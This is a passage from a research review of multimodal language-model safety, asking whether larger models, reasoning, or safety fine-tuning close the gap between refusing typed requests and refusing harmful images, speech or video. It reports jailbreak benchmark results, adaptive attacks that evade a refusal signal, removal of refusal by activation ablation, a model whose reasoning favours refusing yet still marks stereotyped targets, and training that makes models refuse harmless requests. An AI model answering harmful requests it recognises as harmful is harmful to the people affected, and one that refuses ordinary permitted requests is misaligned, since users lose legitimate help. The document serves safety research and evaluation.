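FigStep, HADES and MM-SafetyBench are fixed sets of attacks that were not designed to defeat these repairs, so success against them does not show how a repair would hold up against an attacker who knows how it works. Guo and colleagues list such adaptive attackers as future work and warn that they might look for inputs that fail to trigger the self-rectification signal. A harmful request that failed to trigger it would get ReGap's weaker setting, which either makes no correction or adds drift in five of the nine published combinations of model and input type.

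## Do larger models or multimodal safety training close the gap?

Size alone does not reliably close the gap between typed requests and requests made through images or speech. Safety training on harmful images can close much of it, but the gains often shrink or disappear for kinds of requests the training left out. Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and not every study checks for this.

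### Different sizes of the same model

Li and colleagues tested two families of image-and-text models in more than one size. The table shows how often each model refused the 472 requests in VISAFE-EVAL. In the last column, the harmful picture came with an unrelated harmless question, so refusing was unnecessary.

| Model | Harmful request, typed | Neutral question, request written in the image | Neutral question, harmful picture | Unrelated question, harmful picture |
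|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 89.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.6% | 88.7% | 24.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% | 5.5% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.1% | 55.4% | 8.4% |

Qwen3-VL's refusal rate for harmful pictures rose by 33 percentage points from 2 to 8 billion parameters, but did not change from 8 to 32 billion. The larger InternVL3.5 model refused slightly less often than the smaller one. With 472 requests, chance could produce a difference of two or three points, so only Qwen3-VL's 33-point rise is a clear change.

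The smallest Qwen3-VL model, 2B, was the worst at judging when a harmful picture was relevant to the request. Its refusal rate was only 15 percentage points higher when the user asked how to do what the picture showed than when the user asked about something else. For the 8B and 32B models, the difference was about 64 points. Some of the 2B model's refusals therefore reflect a general tendency to refuse requests with images.

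The 2B model may have done worse because it could not tell what some pictures showed. It also refused fewer of the requests written in images, which suggests that it read the text less well. Alibaba may also have used different training data or safety training for the three sizes, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of size.

The two LLaVA-1.5 models in the blank-image tests described earlier are a closer match, because they share a design and differ mainly in the size of their Vicuna backbone. When harmful typed requests came with pictures, the 13B model gave unsafe replies about half as often as the 7B model, but still far more often than it did without a picture. This comparison covers only one pair of models from 2023, and the harm was stated in the typed text.

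The number of neurons that drive refusal of typed requests doesn't grow steadily with model size. Li and colleagues counted the most in the 8B Qwen3-VL model, and slightly fewer in the larger InternVL3.5 model than in the smaller one. They suggest that the count depends on the model's safety training. But they tested only the 500 highest-ranked candidates in each round, whatever the model's size, so their method could miss neurons in a large model that spreads refusal across more of them.

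### A larger model that accepts speech and video

Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and Qwen3-Omni-30B on the same harmful requests. When the requests were spoken, the larger model gave harmful answers to 20.8% of them, compared with 56.6% for the smaller model. The larger model did no better on images, with 83.8% compared with 82.1%, and somewhat worse on video. It did better on MM-SafetyBench, whose requests combine images with typed questions.

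The larger model scored twice as high on the MMMU-Pro image exam, but understanding images much better evidently does not guarantee that a model will refuse harmful images.

These two models differ in more than size. Qwen3-Omni is from a later generation and was trained on different data. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its full name, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, indicates about 3 billion active parameters, so by that measure the two models are about the same size.

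The scoring makes the comparison even harder because the Omni-SafetyBench rates exclude replies that show no understanding of the request. Suppose a small model understood 200 of 500 requests and gave harmful answers to 164, while a larger one understood 450 and gave harmful answers to 378. They would score 82% and 84%, but the larger model would have given more than twice as many harmful answers. The published scores for images could hide such a difference because Guo and colleagues do not report how many requests each model understood.

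### Reasoning models and natively multimodal models

Reasoning before replying seems to make some models less safe with pictures. The two reasoning models that Li and colleagues tested had the lowest refusal rates of the ten models. Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning version refused little more than half as many harmful pictures as its standard version, and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only about one in ten.

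A reasoning model could settle on an innocent reading of the picture, or it could recognise the harm while reasoning and answer anyway. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, found the second pattern in VisionReasoner-7B, which writes out its reasoning before marking a place in an image. They asked it to pick out people based on stereotypes, such as which group in a street scene uses drugs. Its written reasoning supported refusing 64.5% of these requests, but it marked a target in more than 99% of them.

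VisionReasoner specialises in locating objects, so it may not be typical. A more direct test of Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning version would be to read its reasoning on the harmful pictures it answered and count how often that reasoning mentions the harm.

Li and colleagues' results do not show a clear advantage for models that developers describe as natively multimodal, though these might be expected to treat pictures more like text than models adapted by adding an image encoder later. The six adapted models refused 68% of harmful pictures on average, and the four natively multimodal ones refused 61%. Two of those four are the reasoning models. The other two, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B, averaged 91%, but two of the adapted models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, came close at 89% each. With so few models, differences between developers could easily outweigh the effect of the design.

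### Fine-tuning on harmful images

Guo and colleagues also tried two kinds of safety training on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, using 1,000 examples for each. One used VLGuard, a set of image-and-text requests with safe replies, which is unrelated to the detectors with similar names. The other used SPA-VL, which has a preferred and a rejected reply to each image and question, and trained the model to make the preferred reply more likely. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

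| Harmful requests | No extra training | VLGuard | SPA-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 82.1% | 34.1% | 63.2% |
| Video | 65.6% | 72.8% | 88.6% |
| Audio | 56.6% | 37.4% | 45.8% |
| Audio with typed text | 48.8% | 21.0% | 35.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 76.8% | 36.2% | 67.4% |
| AudioJailBench | 49.6% | 20.8% | 31.8% |

VLGuard training lowered the rate for images by 48 points. It also helped with speech, although its examples contained no audio. The model may use the same mechanism to refuse image and speech inputs, which would fit Foo and Lee's finding that a direction fitted on text controls refusal of speech. The training may also have made the model more likely to refuse in general.

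Neither kind of training helped with video. The score is based on at most 500 requests, so chance could explain part of the 7-point rise after VLGuard training, but not the 23-point rise after SPA-VL training. Some of the rise may come from the scoring, because more of the trained model's answers would be counted if more of them showed that it had understood the video.

The scoring also puts SPA-VL at a disadvantage. In the examples that Guo and colleagues used, the rejected reply was a plain refusal and the preferred one was a safe, informative answer. The training therefore taught the model to avoid plain refusals, but the test counted any reply that was not a refusal as a successful attack, even one that explained the dangers of the request.

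As with ReGap, Guo and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests after either kind of training. Shayegani and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rong and colleagues in which VLGuard training raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate from 21% to 95% on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests meant to catch oversensitive models. If Qwen2.5-Omni-3B changed similarly, much of its gain on harmful images would reflect greater caution about all requests.

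Training also changed how the model wrote its replies. After VLGuard training, its accuracy on OmniBench, a test that combines images and sound, rose from 32.4% to 45.6%. A thousand safety examples are unlikely to have taught it that much about images and sound. Replies count as wrong if the scoring software cannot match them to one of the answer options, so the trained model may have scored higher by stating its choices more clearly.

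### Training for the wrong kind of reply

The form of reply that a user asks for also affects how well safety training carries over. Shayegani and colleagues studied requests to locate something in an image, which a model answers with the coordinates of a point or a box. A robot or a program that clicks on screens can act on these coordinates directly. The researchers built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair used the same image and question, but one asked for a reply in words and the other asked the model to mark the place.

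All five models tested refused the location request less often than the question, in all three kinds of harm. The average refusal rates for questions and location requests were 62.9% and 19.4% for directly harmful requests, 75.9% and 16.7% for requests that relied on stereotypes, and 43.8% and 12.7% for requests that would make a robot cause harm.

The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models, leaving the image encoder and projector unchanged. Each training set had 120 to 300 refusals, 1,548 ordinary location tasks, and at least 1,400 harmless requests that the model should answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they varied the form of the safety examples. The table shows refusal rates, with MOSSBench in the last column.

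| Safety examples used in training | Location requests, direct harm | Location requests, stereotypes | Location requests, robot harm | Questions, direct harm | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.7% | 15.0% | 4.9% | 78.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions and locations | 96.5% | 92.8% | 68.9% | 92.9% | 24.7% |
| Questions only | 1.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 86.5% | 27.3% |
| Locations only | 94.2% | 91.7% | 71.3% | 95.6% | 55.0% |

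Training on refusals to questions made the model refuse more questions but fewer location requests. Training on refusals to location requests made it refuse more of both. None of the training sets included robot requests, so the rise in refusals of those requests from 4.9% to about 70% shows that the training carried over to an unfamiliar kind of harm. The model trained on both forms refused 97.2% of robot requests when the target was a person, 64.0% when it was property and 59.0% when it was the robot itself.

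The comparison between forms is not quite even, because the questions-only mixture had 20 refusals and the locations-only mixture had 100. Shayegani and colleagues argue that 20 were enough to raise refusals of questions. But training on ordinary location tasks probably also taught the model to answer every location request with coordinates, and only the mixtures with location refusals included examples that could counteract this. Training on 100 refusals to questions would test the claim more fairly.

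The harmless examples mattered just as much. Without them, the model refused at least 99.8% of harmful location requests, but it also refused every harmless request in the stereotype test. The locations-only model refused 55% of harmless questions because its harmless examples covered only location requests.

### Changes in the activations after training

To see how their training had changed the two models internally, Shayegani and colleagues fitted a harmful-minus-benign direction on typed requests. They scored each location request or question along it, with 0 for the average harmless typed request and 1 for the average harmful one. Before training, harmful location requests scored close to 0, while scores for the matching questions were more spread out and reached closer to 1. After training, both sets of scores moved towards 1, and those for location requests moved more. Harmless requests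 stayed near 0.

This is evidence that the training was selective, but weaker evidence that the models had learned to recognise harm. The activations come from the last input token, where a model that has learned to refuse these requests should score higher even if it is no better at recognising harm.

Before training, the location version of a request scored as more harmless than the other version, even though both had the same image and the same harmful question. VisionReasoner's scores were also low on the stereotype requests, where its reasoning usually favoured refusing. A model can therefore recognise harm and still have a low score at the last token. The two versions of each request used different instruction templates, which could explain part of the difference in scores.

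Balaji and colleagues found that training can change a model's answers to images while barely changing its activations. They used unlearning, a kind of training that makes chosen replies less likely. For a harmful request, its harmful reply, a stock refusal and a benign input, the model minimises

L = −0.5 · CE(harmful reply) + CE(refusal) + KL(original ‖ trained, on the benign input).

CE is large when the model assigns a reply low probability, so the first term trains the model to avoid the harmful reply and the second trains it to refuse. The KL term penalizes drift from the original model's predictions on benign inputs, which protects the model's general abilities.

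After this training on typed requests alone, the share of harmful image requests that LLaVA-1.5 answered without a stock refusal fell from 86% to about 1%. But its activations for images before and after training had a similarity score of 0.95, where 1 means they have the same structure. Balaji and colleagues conclude that the training moved a boundary near the output and left the model's representation of the images mostly unchanged. That would fit a change in refusal better than a change in recognition. The score compares whole activations, though, so a change along one harm direction among thousands of dimensions might barely affect it.

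### Safety training on one kind of input

That LLaVA-1.5 test used images from FigStep, which contain written requests. The later test, in which the suppressed behaviour returned, used 90 images of words in 11 more varied styles. The two tests therefore compare different styles of drawn words, rather than pictures with drawn words as described earlier. Balaji and colleagues have no result for photographs after text training.

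The headline figures also mix two measures. The 0.4% rate on FigStep came from a safety classifier, while the 58% to 69% on the varied images is the share of replies without a stock refusal phrase. The classifier rated between 16% and 39% of replies to the varied images unsafe. By either measure, the training still worked much less well on unfamiliar styles, but it had not lost most of its effect. The true rate probably lies between the two measures, since human annotators found that the classifier missed about half of all unsafe replies and about three-quarters of those from trained models.

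Training on images also reduced unsafe replies to typed requests, though to different degrees in the three models. On 72 typed requests, the classifier's count of unsafe replies fell from 26 to 10 in LLaVA-1.5, from 23 to 7 in IDEFICS and from 11 to 2 in InstructBLIP. Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences to how each model connects images to its backbone. InstructBLIP passes 32 vectors per image to the backbone, while LLaVA-1.5 passes 576. The counts are too small to rank the designs with much confidence, and the three models also differ in their encoders and training data.

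To find out which part of a model to train, the researchers trained the image encoder, the parts that connect it to the backbone, and the backbone separately. The models became safer on typed requests only when they trained the backbone, so they concluded that safety training doesn't need to include the other parts. But a typed request to LLaVA-1.5 never passes through its encoder or projector, so training those parts could not have changed the reply. The test therefore doesn't show whether training them would help with images.

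Balaji and colleagues' own method, CrossInf, trains only the parts of the backbone that most affect the other kind of input. It estimates which parts these are from a small sample of that input and freezes the rest. In LLaVA-1.5, unsafe replies to typed requests after image training fell from 10 of 72 to 1. The share of replies without a stock refusal rose from 40.3% to 43.1%, which Balaji and colleagues attribute to garbled replies that the phrase search counted as answers.

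CrossInf's results on the varied images depend on how much of InstructBLIP is trained. CrossInf trained 30% of the model's parts in its main tests, but the improvement it highlights, a drop in the share of replies without a refusal from 57.7% to 13.5%, came from training 10%. At 30%, that share rose to 63.5%. The classifier found no unsafe replies at either setting, but it misses many, so this is only modestly reassuring.

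### Making images and speech more like text

Developers could instead train a model to represent images more like the matching text, so that refusal learned on text applies to both. This approach appeals to researchers partly because harmful images, recordings and videos are harder to collect than harmful text, as Xu and colleagues and *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* point out.

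In the comparison of models and text backbones described earlier, Xu and colleagues also tested the toxic images themselves. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic response to at most 6% of images in any category, a far smaller share than for captions. A LLaVA model built on Mistral avoided a toxic response to between 12% and 52% of captions but at most 2% of images. The captions, written by another model, named what was in the picture, which gave the text versions some advantage.

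Xu and colleagues' method, Text-Guided Alignment, modifies the training stage in which a model learns to handle images. For each training image, it retrieves related text and uses that text to guide the image's activations towards those of text with the same meaning. They report that the model's refusal of harmful content carried over from text to images without any training on harmful images, and that the model kept its general abilities.

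If this approach works by reusing text safety, the text backbone roughly limits how well it can work. A perfectly aligned version of the Mistral-based model would still describe about half or more of the toxic images in every category, because it does the same with captions. The approach therefore suits a backbone that already refuses well.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, worked directly on a model's activations for speech input. They had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite each of 700 harmful questions as a similar harmless one. For instance, a question about teaching a dog to kill cats became one about teaching it to befriend them. They then converted all 1,400 questions to speech.

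They noticed that the three Qwen audio models they studied usually open a refusal with the word "I". The model's score for that word is a weighted sum of the numbers in its final activation:

score("I") = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ.

To find the numbers that matter, they compared the activations for harmful speech, accompanied by a typed instruction to refuse, with those for the harmless partners. They kept the differences that raised the score for "I" the most and set the others to zero, which gave a vector Δ. Then they trained each model so that its final activations moved towards

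h + Δ for harmful speech, and h − Δ for harmless speech,

where h is the original model's activation. They changed only the backbone and left the audio encoder alone.

Yang and colleagues report that the models became much safer on speech, typed text and the two combined, while refusals of harmless questions rose by only 0.88% on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals caused more needless refusals. The closely matched questions probably helped, because a model can't tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones by topic. In a separate comparison, ordinary fine-tuning with matched questions caused 6.19% fewer needless refusals than fine-tuning without them, and the models were similarly safe.

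The method changes the model's understanding of harm less than its name suggests. The final activation directly determines the first word of the reply, so adding Δ amounts to training the model to begin its reply to a harmful spoken question with "I". To do this only for the harmful question in each pair, the model must use some difference in meaning between the two questions. But it may already have represented that difference, and the training may only have connected it to refusal.

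### Can edits to the activations undo safety training?

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's text safety survives when a developer adds image input. Xu and colleagues found that their models' refusals of typed text hardly changed. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites work in which training on images weakened the safety a model inherited from its text backbone, and a small set of safety examples restored it. The paper also raises the question of whether safety added through training would survive a direct change to the model's activations. Earlier studies of requests that are harmful only when image and text are combined had not tested this.

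Arditi and colleagues' ablations on text models give reason to doubt it, because removing one direction stopped most refusals in models with extensive safety training. The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B would be a good model for the same test. If ablating its text-fitted direction stopped refusals of both location requests and questions, the training would have connected location requests to the existing refusal mechanism. If it stopped only refusals of questions, the model would have learned a separate response to location requests.

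### Closed models

Shayegani and colleagues tested five models, including two closed ones with reasoning switched off. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more than any other model, but only 74.1% of directly harmful location requests, compared with 93.6% of the matching questions. It refused 39.6% of the robot requests and 86.0% of the matching questions. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash refused between 3.7% and 7.7% of location requests, depending on the kind of harm. A general instruction to refuse dangerous or unethical requests raised refusals of directly harmful location requests to 88.8% for Claude and 20.9% for Gemini. Gemini 3.5 Flash also judged the replies, including its own.

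Other tests find that stronger models can handle images well in some settings. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) tests LLaVA-7B, LLaMA-3.2-90B and Claude Opus 4.5 on conversations of several turns, comparing versions with an image to versions that describe the scene in words. It reports that the stronger models were more alert to risk with the image than with the description. The three models have different developers and very different training, so the result cannot be attributed to size.

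A gap remains in other tests. *MMAligner* (2026) found that refusals fell by 31.61% on average in four open models when typed requests were replaced with image-and-text versions of the same meaning. These models and some closed ones refused between 0.6% and 57% of the harmful image-and-text requests. *MMAligner* attributes the drop to a failure of refusal because most of the answers were relevant. A relevant answer shows that the model understood what the user wanted, but not that it recognised the request as harmful.

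For speech, the choice of model can matter more than whether a request is spoken or typed. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Microsoft's Phi4 refused more harmful requests overall than Qwen2. Phi4's replies were slightly more toxic when the request was spoken, while Qwen2's were slightly more toxic when it was typed.

Outside researchers cannot read the activations of closed models, so they can measure only behavior. They can see that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses a harmful question and then marks the place the question is about, but not whether the harm signal was weaker when it marked the place. Anthropic could find out by running the ablation and probe tests on its own model.
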